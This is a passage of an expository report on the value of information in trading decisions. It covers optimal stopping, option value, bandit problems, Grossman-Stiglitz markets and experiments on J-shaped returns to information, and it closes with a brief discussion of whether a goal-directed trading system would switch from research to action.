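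Let V(n) be the value of n reports at full stakes. Reading k more is worthwhile if

0.85^k × V(n + k) > V(n)

In words, the extra reports must raise the value of her bet by more than enough to make up for the shrinkage. Two more reports leave her with 72% of the stakes, so they have to raise the value by at least 38%. Going from one report to three raises it by 48%, but going from three to five raises it by only 23%. If research is continuous and the stakes shrink at a rate δ, the best stopping time satisfies

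V′(t) / V(t) = δ

At that point, the percentage rate at which research improves her result has fallen to the percentage rate at which delay reduces it.

She can do better by deciding after each report whether to read another. The best rule is to read until one side leads by two reports, as it was when reports cost $4 each. This rule is worth $22.12, compared with $18.18 for always reading three. It is best when each report shrinks the stakes by about 10% to 26%. If they shrink faster, she should bet after the first report.

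Delay affects her differently from a fee. If reports cost more than $20 each, she should read none. But if they are free, she should always read at least one, even if the delay shrinks the stakes by 90%, because without a report her expected profit is zero. She loses the most from delay when she already has a good bet. With a lead of two, her bet is worth $38.46, and waiting for one more report would reduce that by $5.77.

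### Why it can pay to wait

Waiting can also be valuable if news will arrive in the meantime and the agent can't undo its action. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates this with a firm that could build a widget factory for $800. The factory would make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

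If the firm builds now, it spends $800 for income with an expected value of $1,100 today, so its expected profit is $300. If it waits a year, it can see whether the price has risen and build only if it has. There is a 50% chance of that, and the firm would then spend $800, which is $727 in today's money, for income worth $1,500 today. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × ($1,500 − $727) = $386, so the firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

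We can split the $86 difference into the cost of delay and the value of the news. A firm that waited a year and then built regardless of the price would expect $273. It would lose $100 of income and save $73 in interest, so delay alone costs $27. Knowing the price before building is worth $114, because half the time the firm avoids a factory that would have lost it $227. Like a report, the option to wait is valuable because it lets the firm choose after it has learned something.

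If the firm had to build now or never, it should build. It should also build now if it could sell the factory for $800 a year later, because it would collect the first year's income and could still sell if the price turned out to be low. That plan would be worth $414. Waiting is best only because the firm can delay building and can't reverse it afterward.

Business schools usually teach that a project is worth starting if its expected income is worth at least as much as it costs. Pindyck argues that this rule leaves out the value of the option to wait, which a firm gives up by investing. In the example, the factory's income is worth $1,100, but the firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the price were going to be $200 or nothing, building now would still be worth $300, but waiting would be worth $636.

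A trader can usually sell a listed share again at little cost, so this argument gives her only a weak reason to delay. The reason is stronger for someone buying a whole company or paying a large one-off cost to start trading in a new market. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Entry into New Markets* (Banerjee and Breon-Drish, 2018) models a trader who can choose when to enter a market in response to public news, and finds that she should delay her entry.

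### Where information is worth most to someone who can wait

Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, study an investor who can pay once to start a project and can't get the money back. The project's profits fluctuate around a trend that grows at one of two rates, and she doesn't know which. She can wait as long as she likes before investing, and she gradually learns about the growth rate by watching the profits. Gierens and Neumann prove that she should invest when the current profit reaches a threshold, which is lower the more confident she is that growth is high.

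Suppose the project costs $100, the interest rate is 5%, and profits grow by an average of either 1% or 3% a year, with an annual volatility of 20%. By the formulas for known growth, an investor who knew growth was 3% should wait until profits reached $7.70 a year. The project would then be worth $385, nearly four times its cost. If she knew growth was 1%, she should wait for $8.70. An investor who thinks the two rates are equally likely should invest somewhere between $8.25 and $8.70.

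Once profits are above $8.70, learning the growth rate is worth nothing, because she should invest immediately whichever rate is true. When profits are very low, it is worth little, because she won't be investing soon in either case. In between, not knowing the rate can lead her to invest too late if growth is high, or too early if it is low, compared with an investor who knows the rate.

In all of Gierens and Neumann's numerical experiments, information was worth most when profits were below the uninformed investor's threshold but above the threshold for an investor who knew that growth was high. This maximum value was largest when the uninformed investor was moderately unsure of the growth rate, but even then it was generally less than 10% of the project's cost. These patterns come from computed examples, whereas their theorems imply that information is worth nothing when profits are above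 the top threshold.

They also found that when profits reveal the growth rate faster, the investor should wait for a higher profit level before investing. Yet she would pay less to be told the growth rate at once, since she would soon learn it herself. The amount she would pay for research is therefore a poor guide to how long she should wait. An investor with a good free source of news may have a strong reason to wait even if she would pay little for a report.

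### Trades that teach

This report has so far treated research and action as separate steps, but a trade can itself provide information. In the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option by using it. Georgiadis-Harris (2021), in *Information Acquisition and the Timing of Actions*, notes that the cost of information in such problems is an opportunity cost.

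Suppose the trader makes a series of bets, each of which wins or loses $100. Her familiar method is to follow one free report each time, which wins 60% of the time and earns $20 a trade on average. She could instead try a new method. She knows nothing about it, so she treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and expects to make $0 on her first trade. If she wins that trade, she should expect the method to win two-thirds of the time, which makes the next trade worth about $33 on average. If she loses, she should expect it to win only one-third of the time, so she should go back to her familiar method.

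Backward induction gives the value of trying the new method first.

| Trades left | Expected profit given up on the first trade | Expected gain on later trades | Net result of trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $0.00 | −$20.00 |
| 2 | $20.00 | $6.67 | −$13.33 |
| 3 | $20.00 | $16.67 | −$3.33 |
| 4 | $20.00 | $26.67 | +$6.67 |
| 5 | $20.00 | $37.33 | +$17.33 |

Exploration is worth less when fewer trades remain, because the first trial always costs $20 but she can use what she learns only in later trades. She should try the new method if she has at least four trades left and otherwise keep to the familiar one, even though she knows just as much about the new method in both cases.

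Backward induction becomes laborious when there are many options and no fixed end date. John Gittins and D. M. Jones found a simpler solution in the 1970s. For each option, the agent calculates a number, now known as the Gittins index, and then uses the option with the highest index. If r(t) is the payoff from using the option for the t-th time, counting from zero, and γ is the weight the agent gives to each period relative to the one before, the index is

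max over τ of E[ sum over t < τ of γ^t × r(t) ] ÷ E[ sum over t < τ of γ^t ]

Here τ is a rule for when to give the option up. The index is the highest average payoff per period that the agent can get from the option by choosing when to drop it. If the option's average payoff is known, the index equals that payoff. An option whose average payoff is unknown has an index higher than its expected payoff, because the agent can keep the option if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't.

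Suppose there is a 10% chance that each trade will be the trader's last, so γ is 0.9. The index of the new method is then about $41 a trade, the same as for a method known to succeed 70% of the time. This is higher than the $20 from her familiar method, so she should try the new one. If the chance is 50%, the index is only about $12, so she should keep using the familiar method.

The rule is optimal if the options are independent, each changes only when the agent uses it, γ is constant, and there is no fixed end date. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best option. When γ is 0.9, one loss at the start lowers the new method's index to about $0, so the trader goes back to her familiar method. Because she already knows the familiar method's success rate, she never has a reason to try the new one again. If the new method wins 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that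 it loses its first trade and she never discovers how good it is.

A trader can sometimes learn about a method without using it. Since prices are public, she could keep trading in her usual way and record what the new method would have earned. *Ex Ante and Scenario-Conditional Value of Information in Dynamic Portfolio Choice* describes a similar overlap between learning and trading, though not in a bandit problem.

 

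That 2026 paper compares three kinds of investor, all of whom can trade before they are sure of a share's average growth rate. One gains nothing from later learning, one learns from prices, and one also follows other sources. Learning from prices is valuable, and following other sources adds to that value, up to the limit set by perfect information.

Some facts are available only to an owner. Tolonen-Weckström (2025), in *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem*, considers an investor who buys into a project in several equal steps and can't sell. Each purchase gives her access to past information that outsiders can't see, such as a company's unreported intellectual property or the way its staff work together. The value of a step is its own expected profit plus the expected value of the remaining steps, given what she will have learned. Tolonen-Weckström proves that at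 each step the investor should invest once her confidence in the project reaches a certain threshold.

Suppose the trader can buy a private company in two halves. Each half will gain her $50 if the company is sound and lose her $50 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 45% chance that it is sound. She expects to lose $10 if she buys both halves at once and $5 if she buys only one. But once she owns one half, she can read the company's books and find out whether it is sound. She then buys the second half only if it is, which adds an expected gain of 0.45 × $50 = $22.50. The whole plan has an expected gain of $17.50, so she should buy the first half even though she expects to lose money on it. If she insisted on finishing her research before buying anything, she would make nothing.

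### Why research starts again

An agent that has started acting may need to gather information again, because knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the trader bets on the same share every week, and each week there is a 10% chance that its direction reverses. After reading two more reports of a rise than of a fall, she is 69.2% sure of a rise, and her bet is worth $38.46. If she reads nothing for a week, her confidence falls to 0.692 × 0.9 + 0.308 × 0.1 = 65.4%, and the bet is worth $30.77. Each further week without reading reduces the remaining value by a fifth. After three weeks the bet is worth $19.69, slightly less than one based on a single fresh report.

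Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, works out when such an agent should do more research. The world switches back and forth at random between two states, and the agent earns more if its current action suits the current state. It can't see the state or its earnings. If it does no research for a time t, its probability p that the world is in a given state moves towards the long-run share of time π that the world spends there:

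p(t) = e^(−λt) × p + (1 − e^(−λt)) × π

Here λ measures how quickly the world changes. Each round of research has a fixed cost, plus a cost that depends on how much more certain the agent expects to become. If the world never changed, the agent would do research at most once.

Barilla proves that in a changing world the agent eventually either gives up research for good or settles into a regular cycle. In the cycle, it does enough research to reach one of two levels of confidence, acts on what it has learned while its confidence declines, and starts researching again when that confidence reaches a lower limit. The agent doesn't top up its knowledge constantly because of the fixed cost.

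In one of Barilla's examples, an investor chooses between two risky assets. One has an average return of 4 and the other 1, but they sometimes swap. She does research until she is 94.7% sure which asset is better, then waits until her confidence has fallen to 81.7% before she looks again. About 85% of the time, she finds that the same asset is probably still better. The research is worthwhile because she changes her mind in the other 15% of rounds.

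A faster-changing world doesn't always call for more frequent research. When the two states are equivalent apart from their labels, an agent in an almost unchanging world can wait a very long time between rounds of research, and it should look more often as the rate of change rises from there. But faster change also makes each finding useful for a shorter time. Above a certain rate, research is no longer worthwhile, and just below that rate, the agent should wait longer between rounds as the world changes faster. Between these two ranges, the best time between rounds can rise and fall.

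Whether an agent ever starts doing research can depend on how much it knew at the beginning. Suppose the investor must pay a broker's fee to hold risky assets. If she starts out too unsure, the first round of research may cost more than all its future benefits are worth, so she never does any and keeps her money in a safe asset. An investor with the same costs and aims who starts out better informed may find it worthwhile to keep her knowledge up to date for ever. So an agent that does no research hasn't necessarily learned enough already.

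The time between rounds can also depend on what the agent found last time. In an example where one state of the market offers higher returns with more risk, the investor waits more than twice as long after bad news as after good news. Real investors also tend to check their portfolios less often after poor results, which economists call the ostrich effect. Barilla warns that this match shows only that a rational investor could behave this way, and doesn't prove that real investors' behaviour is rational.

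If the fixed cost is close to zero, the cycle turns into continuous monitoring. The investor does just enough research to keep her confidence from declining. In the long run she alternates between only two portfolios, switching when rare news arrives. Someone watching her trades would see long periods without change, but she would be doing research throughout.

### Preparing for a chance to act

In all these cases the agent chooses when to act. Georgiadis-Harris considers an agent that must wait for an opportunity, which will come at an unknown time and won't last. The agent could be an analyst who studies the economy without knowing when a client will ask for advice, or a drug company comparing two vaccine technologies before the next pandemic. Research doesn't delay action here, so the agent decides what kind of evidence to look for while waiting.

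The agent can design its research freely, but can gather only a limited amount of information per unit of time. It could collect many small pieces of evidence or look for a breakthrough that would change its mind. Georgiadis-Harris proves that it should almost always look for a single breakthrough, and that with two possible actions, the breakthrough should be one that contradicts its current plan. If the analyst intends to tell clients to invest, she should look for evidence that they shouldn't. She should gather evidence in small pieces only when she is exactly at the point where further research is worth most.

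The reasoning resembles the rule that information has value only if it could change a decision. The analyst already has a plan for when the client arrives, so evidence in favour of it would not change her advice. If she finds no evidence against the plan, she gradually becomes more confident that it is right.

The best breakthrough to look for depends on a trade-off between how often it arrives and how much it changes her beliefs. Let x be her current probability that the economy is good and y her probability after a breakthrough. V is the value of her position with the best research, U is its value if she learns nothing more, and G measures certainty. The solution satisfies

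ρ × (V(x) − U(x)) = κ × max over y of [ V(y) − V(x) − V′(x)(y − x) ] ÷ [ G(y) − G(x) − G′(x)(y − x) ]

where ρ is the rate at which opportunities arrive, adjusted for discounting, and κ is the limit on information per unit of time. (When gathering small pieces of evidence is best, y approaches x.) The top of the fraction is what a breakthrough adds to her prospects, and the bottom is how much of her capacity it uses. She should look for the breakthrough that adds most per unit of capacity.

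Suppose the trader is 80% sure of a rise and is waiting for a chance to place her usual $100 bet. If her capacity is measured in bits, news that would lower her confidence to 40% uses 0.55 bits, and news that would lower it to 20% uses 1.2 bits. She could therefore get the weaker news about twice as often. But switching her bet to a fall improves her expected result by only $40 at 40%, compared with $120 at 20%. The stronger news is therefore worth $100 per bit and the weaker news $73, so she should look for the stronger news if we ignore anything she might learn later.

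As the analyst becomes more confident, she should look for rarer but more convincing breakthroughs. When she is less sure, she is more likely to give bad advice if a client arrives soon, so getting some news quickly matters more.

The advice is nearly the opposite for an agent that can choose when to act and loses by waiting. Georgiadis-Harris reports that earlier work by Weijie Zhong found such an agent should look for evidence that confirms what it already believes, and act as soon as it finds some. Confirmation is useful to this agent because it ends the delay. An analyst who can publish her recommendation at any time should therefore do different research from one who has to wait for a client, even if both have the same beliefs and payoffs.

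This difference depends on the trader being able to design the evidence. In Liang and colleagues' model, where the sources are fixed, the best order of research stays the same even if an outside event sets the deadline. A trader who can commission any study she likes should first find out whether she or someone else will decide when she acts.

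## How other traders change what information is worth

So far the trader has been able to bet at even odds no matter what she has learned. In a real market, the price sets the odds, and the price depends on what other traders know.

Suppose the share costs $100 today and will be worth either $200 or nothing, with equal probability. The trader gains or loses $100 whether she buys one share or sells one short (borrows a share, sells it and buys it back later), as in her usual bet. If she alone reads a report that points to a rise, the share is worth $120 to her on average, so she expects to make $20 by buying it for $100.

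Now suppose other traders have read the same report, and their buying has raised the price to $120. If she buys a share, she has a 60% chance of gaining $80 and a 40% chance of losing $120, so her average gain is $0. The report is still right 60% of the time, but it is worth nothing to her.

### Facts that the price leaves out

Other traders' knowledge can also make a fact they don't have more valuable. At even odds, a second report alone was worth nothing to the trader. At a price of $120, it is worth nearly as much as the first. If the second report also points to a rise, which happens 52% of the time, the share is worth $138.46 on average and she gains $18.46 by buying. If it points to a fall, the share is worth $100 on average and she gains $20 by selling at $120. Averaged over the two cases, the second report is worth $19.20.

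The same happens to the trader who is 80% sure of a rise. At even odds, one report was worth nothing to her. But if everyone else is also 80% sure, the share costs $160 and she expects to make nothing from buying or selling. One report is then worth $12.80 to her. A price that matches her beliefs puts the point of the V-shaped graph of her prospects at her current belief, so any relevant news gives her a reason to buy or sell.

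Her own trading moves the price too. Suppose the first report points to a rise, each share that informed traders buy raises the price by $1, and they all pay the final price. If only one trader has read the report and she buys x shares, she expects to make x × ($20 − x). This is highest at ten shares, when she expects to make $100 and the price reaches $110. An eleventh share would still cost less than $120, but it would make the other ten more expensive. If n traders have read the report and each allows for what the others will buy, each buys 20/(n + 1) shares.

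| Traders who have read the report | Expected profit for each | Final price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $110.00 |
| 2 | $44.44 | $113.33 |
| 4 | $16.00 | $116.00 |
| 9 | $4.00 | $118.00 |
| 19 | $1.00 | $119.00 |

If the report costs $4, nine traders can buy it and break even. A tenth would earn only $3.31, so she should not buy it. Anyone who values the report at $100 because it would earn her that much if only she had it will pay far too much. The informed traders profit from people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, and who sell to them too cheaply.

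### Why some traders pay for research and others don't

In this example, traders who haven't read the report learn nothing from the rising price. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz worked out how many traders would pay for research if the others could learn from the price.

In their model, a share will pay u = θ + ε. Any trader can discover θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can discover ε. The traders are alike except that some have paid and some haven't. If we ignore interest, an informed trader wants to hold

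(θ − P) ÷ (a × Var(ε))

shares, where P is the price, a measures her aversion to risk and Var is the variance. An uninformed trader sees only the price, but she knows from experience how prices relate to later payoffs, so she wants to hold

(E[u given P] − P) ÷ (a × Var(u given P))

The number of shares available per trader, x, also varies at random, and uninformed traders can't observe it. A high price could therefore mean that informed traders have good news or that few shares are for sale. Grossman and Stiglitz proved that seeing the price is equivalent to seeing

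θ − (a × Var(ε) ÷ λ) × (x − average x)

where λ is the fraction of traders who are informed. The second term is the noise that hides θ. It shrinks as λ grows, because informed traders then account for more of the demand.

Research becomes less rewarding as more traders do it, for two reasons. The price reveals more of what they have found, so they have less of an advantage over everyone else. There are also fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. The number of informed traders settles where paying and not paying are equally good. We can write this condition as

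c = (1/a) × ½ × ln( Var(u given P) ÷ Var(u given θ) )

Here 1/a is the trader's risk tolerance in dollars, and the rest is the information, in nats, that θ provides about the payoff beyond what the price provides. This is Rice's formula for the value of a signal, except that it excludes information she can get from the price for free.

Suppose the traders' risk tolerance is $1,000, and θ and ε both have a standard deviation of $10. When nobody else is informed, research is worth $347, the same as the first report in the example from Rice's model. If the number of shares per trader has a standard deviation of ten, the formulas give these results:

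| Cost of research | Traders who pay for it | Variation in θ that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70% | 98% |
| $100 | 19% | 78% |
| $200 | 10% | 51% |
| $300 | 5% | 18% |
| Over $347 | None | None |

When research costs $100, fewer than one trader in five does it, yet the rest can learn most of the result from the price. They aren't making a mistake by not paying, because a trader who switched groups would be no better off.

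More noise doesn't make the price less informative. Suppose the standard deviation of the number of shares doubles to twenty. The noise hides the informed traders' knowledge better, so research pays more and more traders do it. If research costs $100, the fraction of traders who pay for it doubles to 38%, and the price again reveals 78% of the variation in θ. Grossman and Stiglitz proved that in their model the additional informed traders exactly offset the additional noise, as long as some traders remain uninformed.

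Better research doesn't always lead more traders to buy it. Those who do get a more accurate estimate of the stock's value, but they then trade more heavily, which reveals more to everyone else through the price. As research becomes nearly perfect, the fraction of traders who pay for it falls towards zero, because a few very confident traders are enough to make the price reveal almost everything.

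### Why a perfectly informative price can't last

If the number of shares is fixed, there is no noise, and everyone can work out θ from the price as long as some traders are informed. Each informed trader then sees that she could stop paying for research and do just as well, so research is worth nothing to her. But if all of them stop, the price carries no information about θ, and research is worth $347 again. So when research costs $100, no fraction of informed traders leaves everyone content with her choice.

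Grossman and Stiglitz used this argument against the claim that prices always fully reflect available information. If they did, traders who paid for information would not get their money back, so they would stop paying for it. The argument assumes that each trader is too small for her decision to affect how much information the price reflects. It also assumes that information is costly, since there is no paradox if everyone can learn θ for free.

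As the noise becomes very small, trading falls towards zero, because nearly everyone has the same beliefs. Running a market costs money, so Grossman and Stiglitz expected such a market to close for lack of trade before its prices became perfectly informative. They described their aim as redefining market efficiency, not destroying it. When research is cheap, prices in their model still reveal most of what informed traders know.

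A trader deciding whether to research a share should ask how much she could learn that the price doesn't already reflect, and whether enough people trade for reasons other than information to make that knowledge profitable. The share being hard to predict is not a good enough reason to research it.

### Markets with several levels of knowledge

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders are either informed or uninformed, and the uninformed know exactly how to interpret the price. Economists at the University of Innsbruck ran experiments in which some people knew a little, others knew more, and all of them had to decide for themselves how to interpret the price.

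*Experimental Studies on the Value of Information in Financial Markets* (Huber, Kirchler and Sutter, 2004) describes seven markets with nine business students in each. Every student started with 40 shares and $1,600 in experimental money, and over 30 periods could post offers to buy or sell shares or accept other students' offers. The experimenters randomly gave each student one of nine levels of information, which the student kept throughout. The student at level 1 knew the dividend the share would pay at the end of the current period, the student at level 2 also knew the next one, and so on up to the student at level 9, who knew nine dividends in advance.

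Students at level 5 had the lowest average return, while those at level 1 earned about the same as the market. Only the best informed did clearly better than the market. The information was free and always correct, so neither its price nor errors in it can explain why the students in the middle lost money.

Seven students per level is a small sample, though. *The value of information in a multi-agent market model*, by Tóth, Scalas and colleagues, reports that levels 8 and 9 did significantly better than levels 3 and 5. The gap between levels 5 and 1 was borderline significant (p = 0.07). The gap between levels 9 and 1 was not significant (p = 0.21), so these seven markets don't even firmly establish that the best-informed traders did better than the least informed.

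Huber, Sutter and Kirchler also tested other kinds of information and other trading rules in *Is more information always better?* (2004), an early version of a 2008 article. Only the very best informed traders significantly outperformed less informed ones. Among traders with anything from no information to an average amount, those who knew more did not earn higher returns. This finding is weaker than the claim that a little knowledge does harm, but it still means that most increases in information were worth nothing to the traders who received them.

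### The J-shaped curve

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Huber's *“J”-shaped returns to timing advantage in access to information*, which reports on 16 markets with 260 students randomly assigned to five levels of information. Ten of the markets were in Innsbruck, with four students at each level, and used advance knowledge of dividends as before. These ten differed mainly in whether students saw past prices in a table or a chart. The other six were at Yale, with two students at each level. Students there at level 5 knew the share's current true value, and each lower level learned it one period later than the level above, so level 1 was four periods behind. The Yale students could also borrow money and sell shares short.

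In all three sets of markets, the graph of returns against information was J-shaped. Level 1 earned close to the market return, levels 2 and 3 mostly earned less, and level 5 earned the most. In both Innsbruck sets, level 1 did significantly better than levels 2 and 3. At Yale, level 1 did significantly better than level 3 but not level 2. Each Innsbruck set had only five markets, and an exact version of Huber's test on five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.06. No single set is strong evidence, but the same pattern in all three is more convincing.

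Some individual results at Yale were extreme. In one market, three students sold short or borrowed more than their whole starting endowment. Compared with the market average, the student at level 1 lost 46%, the one at level 3 lost 75%, and the one at level 5 gained 78%.

The students knew how many people were at each level, so anyone at level 1 knew that everyone at a higher level was better informed. She could have earned the market return by keeping her original shares and cash. If all the students at level 1 did that, those at level 2 would be the least informed people still trading, and they should stop too. Repeating this reasoning, Huber concluded that only level 5 should trade, at prices that reflected everything level 5 knew.

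Everyone traded in the Innsbruck markets, which averaged about 900 transactions each, and the number of transactions per student did not differ significantly between information levels. Prices stayed close to the middle of the five levels' estimates of the share's value (correlations of 0.97, 0.85 and 0.84 in the three sets), and matched the best informed students' estimates less well (0.75, 0.65 and 0.44). Most students seem to have compared the price with their own estimate without considering what the other trader might know.

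An example shows how this could produce a J-shaped curve. Suppose the share's true value changes by $1 a period, traders at level 5 know the current value, and those at each lower level are one period further behind. The price is the middle estimate.

| Recent movement of the true value | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily | $40 | $41 | $42 | $43 | $44 | $42 |
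| Peaked at $44 two periods ago | $42 | $43 | $44 | $43 | $42 | $43 |

While the value is rising steadily, level 5 buys a share worth $44 for $42, and level 1 loses $2 by selling. Knowing more is better at every level. Two periods after the peak, the share is worth $42 again. Level 5 sells at $43 because she knows the value has fallen. Level 1 also sells at $43, but only because she hasn't heard that it rose above $42. Level 3 thinks the share is worth $44, so she buys it for $43 and loses $1.

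Huber's results fit this explanation, though he calls it tentative. When prices were moving steadily in one direction, levels 1 and 2 did worst. At other times, level 3 did worst in all three sets, and level 1, the least informed students, earned more than the market. We therefore shouldn't expect level 1 to do as well if values moved in the same direction for longer.

### How the averagely informed lose their money

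If the least informed traders earn the market return and the best informed earn more, some of those in between must earn less than that, since one trader's gain relative to the market is another's loss. This doesn't explain how they lose. *Trading strategies and trading profits in experimental asset markets with cumulative information* (Stöckl and Kirchler, 2010) examined individual trades in eight markets with 80 students. Two students in each market received no information about the share's value, and the rest had one of four levels.

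A trader can place a limit order, which is an offer to trade at a price she chooses, and wait for someone to accept it. Or she can place a market order, which accepts someone else's offer immediately. A market order is quicker, but she gives up the difference between the best price to buy at and the best price to sell at.

The best informed students made most of their profit when other people accepted their offers, especially at the start of a period and when they had just received important news. Students with average information lost most of their money by accepting offers. Those with the oldest information relied on market orders more than any other group and had the lowest returns. The students with no information mostly posted offers and waited, and earned about the market return.

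So part of the harm came from acting too readily on old news. Someone whose information is three periods out of date may mistake a low offer for a bargain when the seller knows why the price is low, a mistake that a student with no information can't make.

### What the simulations add

Human traders with little information still know something, and they may trade badly for reasons unrelated to information. Tóth and colleagues, who included Huber and Kirchler, therefore simulated a market with ten computer traders. One placed orders at random. The other nine had the nine levels of information from the first experiments, and always bought below their estimate of the share's value and sold above it.

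In 10,000 runs, levels 1 to 5 did worse than the random trader. Level 6 did about as well, and only the best informed beat the market. Nearly all the differences between levels were statistically significant. Since the informed traders applied the same rule without errors, carelessness or emotion isn't needed to explain the experiments' results. But the simulation can't show how often people follow such a rule, because its informed traders are programmed to follow it.

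The random trader's results also depended on the number of traders. It earned 0.1% less than the market when there were ten traders, but 2.7% less when it traded only with levels 1 and 2. Tóth and colleagues attribute this to its effect on the price, which is greater when there are fewer traders. A person who trades at random avoids following stale information, but her own orders can still lower her returns by moving the price.

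In a related simulation, Tóth and Scalas (2007, *The value of information in financial markets*) let the computer traders change their approach. Each trader periodically compared its return with the market's and, if it had fallen behind, switched between using its information and following price trends. Only the best-informed trader gained by sticking to its information about the share's value.

It is less clear how far these results apply to real markets. Huber, Kirchler and Sutter noticed that prices in their experiments resembled real share prices in several ways. For example, very large changes were more common than a normal distribution would predict, and turbulent periods alternated with quiet ones. They said this made them more confident that information and returns are related similarly in real markets. But Tóth and colleagues found similar patterns in a simulation where every trader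 acted at random. The patterns seem to come mainly from the way the market matches orders, so they provide little evidence about what information is worth.

Huber also suggests that the J-shaped curve could explain why most professional fund managers earn less than the market. In a 1965 study, only 26 of 115 funds beat it. Like the students at level 3, fund managers may know a great deal without being insiders. But funds also pay for research and trading, and those costs alone could explain the shortfall. Kirchler (2008) points out in *It is hard to beat the Monkeys* that it is almost impossible to measure how well informed real managers are.

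### Why this doesn't contradict Good's theorem

Good proved that free information can't lower the expected result of a lone agent who uses it as well as possible. A student with an average amount of information could have ignored it, kept her original shares and cash, and earned the market return. She lost money because she used the information badly, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

Kirchler tested this point by simulating a market with four levels of information and a random trader. When all the informed traders had to act on their information, those at the two lowest levels did clearly worse than the random trader. Kirchler then let the informed traders trade at random if that earned them more, and kept adjusting their strategies until none of them could gain by switching. Traders at levels 1 and 2 now ignored their information and earned the same as the random trader, about 1.7%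 below the market average. Traders at level 3 still used their information and did slightly better, but only those at level 4 beat the market.

Kirchler also ran six markets with students and two computer traders that placed random orders, and repeated each market three times with the same people at the same information levels. Students at the two lowest levels and the random traders all finished about 1% below the market, while the best-informed students finished 2.4% above it. These results are closer to the simulation in which traders can ignore their information than to the one in which they can't. The differences in returns hardly shrank with practice, and answers to a questionnaire did not suggest that overconfidence was the cause.

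Free information can also hurt an agent who uses it perfectly, because other people react to her having it. Suppose a dealer sells the $200-or-nothing share at a price that covers its average value to him. The trader has a business reason to own the share that makes it worth an extra $10 to her. If she has read nothing, the dealer charges $100, and she gains $10 by buying.

Now suppose the dealer knows she has read a report but not whether the news in it is good. He realises she will buy only if it is, so he charges $120. She then gains $10 after good news. After bad news the share is worth $90 to her, including the extra $10, so she doesn't buy. On average she gains $5, half what she would have gained without the report.

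If she had read the report secretly, the dealer would still charge $100. She would gain $30 after good news and nothing after bad news, an average of $15. The report is therefore useful to her, and the harm comes from the dealer knowing she has it. Good's proof doesn't cover the case where the dealer knows, because reading the report then changes the price at which she can buy.

### Searching while others search

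A trader who is looking for something that nobody else has found must also allow for the people who are looking for it. Suppose she tests one data source after another for a pattern that predicts the share price. Each test costs $4 and finds a pattern worth anything from $0 to $50 to her, with every value equally likely. She will use only the best one she finds. By Weitzman's rule for opening boxes, she should stop when she finds a pattern worth at least z, where

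$4 = ($50 − z)² ÷ $100

This gives z = $30, so she needs two and a half tests on average. If rivals trade on similar patterns and halve what each one is worth, she should accept any pattern worth about $11 or more, and she needs only 1.8 tests on average. Competition makes her stop sooner and lowers her threshold by more than half, so she settles for a worse pattern even relative to what patterns are now worth.

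Cheaper data can lead a trader to test more or to test less. If a test costs $1 and she has no rivals, she should keep testing until she finds a pattern worth at least $40, which takes five tests on average. But cheap tests also attract rivals. If rivals cut every pattern's value to a tenth, she should accept anything worth $1.84 or more, which takes 1.6 tests on average, fewer than when each test cost $4 and she had no rivals.

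Research can also fail to find anything. Suppose each day of work costs $4 and has a 10% chance of uncovering a fact worth $60, after which she can trade on it and stop. Another day is worth 10% of $60, or $6, which is more than it costs, so she should keep going however many days she has already spent without success. If other people's trading gradually moves the price towards the share's true value, the fact becomes less valuable before she finds it. Once it is worth less than $40, another day is worth less than $4, and she should give up, assuming the fact's value won't recover. She stops because the price has moved, not because of anything she has learned from her research.

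The risk of losing the trade to someone else can lead a trader to stop researching even sooner. Suppose two traders are reading free reports, and only one person will take the other side of the usual $100 bet, first come, first served. Each trader decides in advance to bet after one report or after three. If they order at the same time, each has an even chance of getting the bet. The table shows what the first trader can expect.

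| First trader's plan | Rival bets after one report | Rival bets after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bet after one report | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Bet after three reports | $0.00 | $14.80 |

Each trader does better by betting after one report, whatever the other does. So each expects $10, although each could expect $14.80 if both read three. They stop too early even though reading is free and both calculate correctly. Neither can fix this alone, because the one who reads more will lose the bet to the other.

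In an ordinary market, being second is less harmful because she can still trade at the new price. Suppose her rival has read one report and traded until the price reached $120. That report is now worth nothing to her, but a second report that the market hasn't seen is still worth $19.20. The risk that a rival will trade first is therefore a good reason to hurry if they are both reading the same things, but a much weaker one if she is studying something her rivals have ignored.

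## Will a goal-directed system switch from research to action?

The calculations so far give the point at which a trader should stop reading and bet. Whether a system that pursues a goal, such as a trading program, would actually stop is a separate question. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The system wants trading profit and values knowledge only as a means to it.
2. Further knowledge eventually adds little to its expected profit.
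3. Research costs something, or takes time and money that the system could use better elsewhere.
4. The system can tell when more research is worth less than it costs.

It therefore stops researching and trades.

The last step also depends on having a trade worth making. Suppose the trader pays a $25 fee for every bet and $4 for each report. Any plan that involves reading reports would then lose her at least $1 on average, so a system in her position would neither do research nor trade.

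### Wanting knowledge for its own sake

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals will tend to value many kinds of information, because better decisions help with almost any goal. If a trading program values reports only for this reason, they have no value to it once it has placed its last bet. Bostrom compares this to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has less need to process information and digests part of its own brain.

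Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might prefer to know less. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, and storing and processing it can take substantial resources. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need much knowledge of its own. Some agents have final goals that include not knowing certain things, like a person who doesn't want to hear how a film ends. Ignorance can also help in dealings with others, as it did for the trader whose dealer charged her less when he knew she had read nothing.

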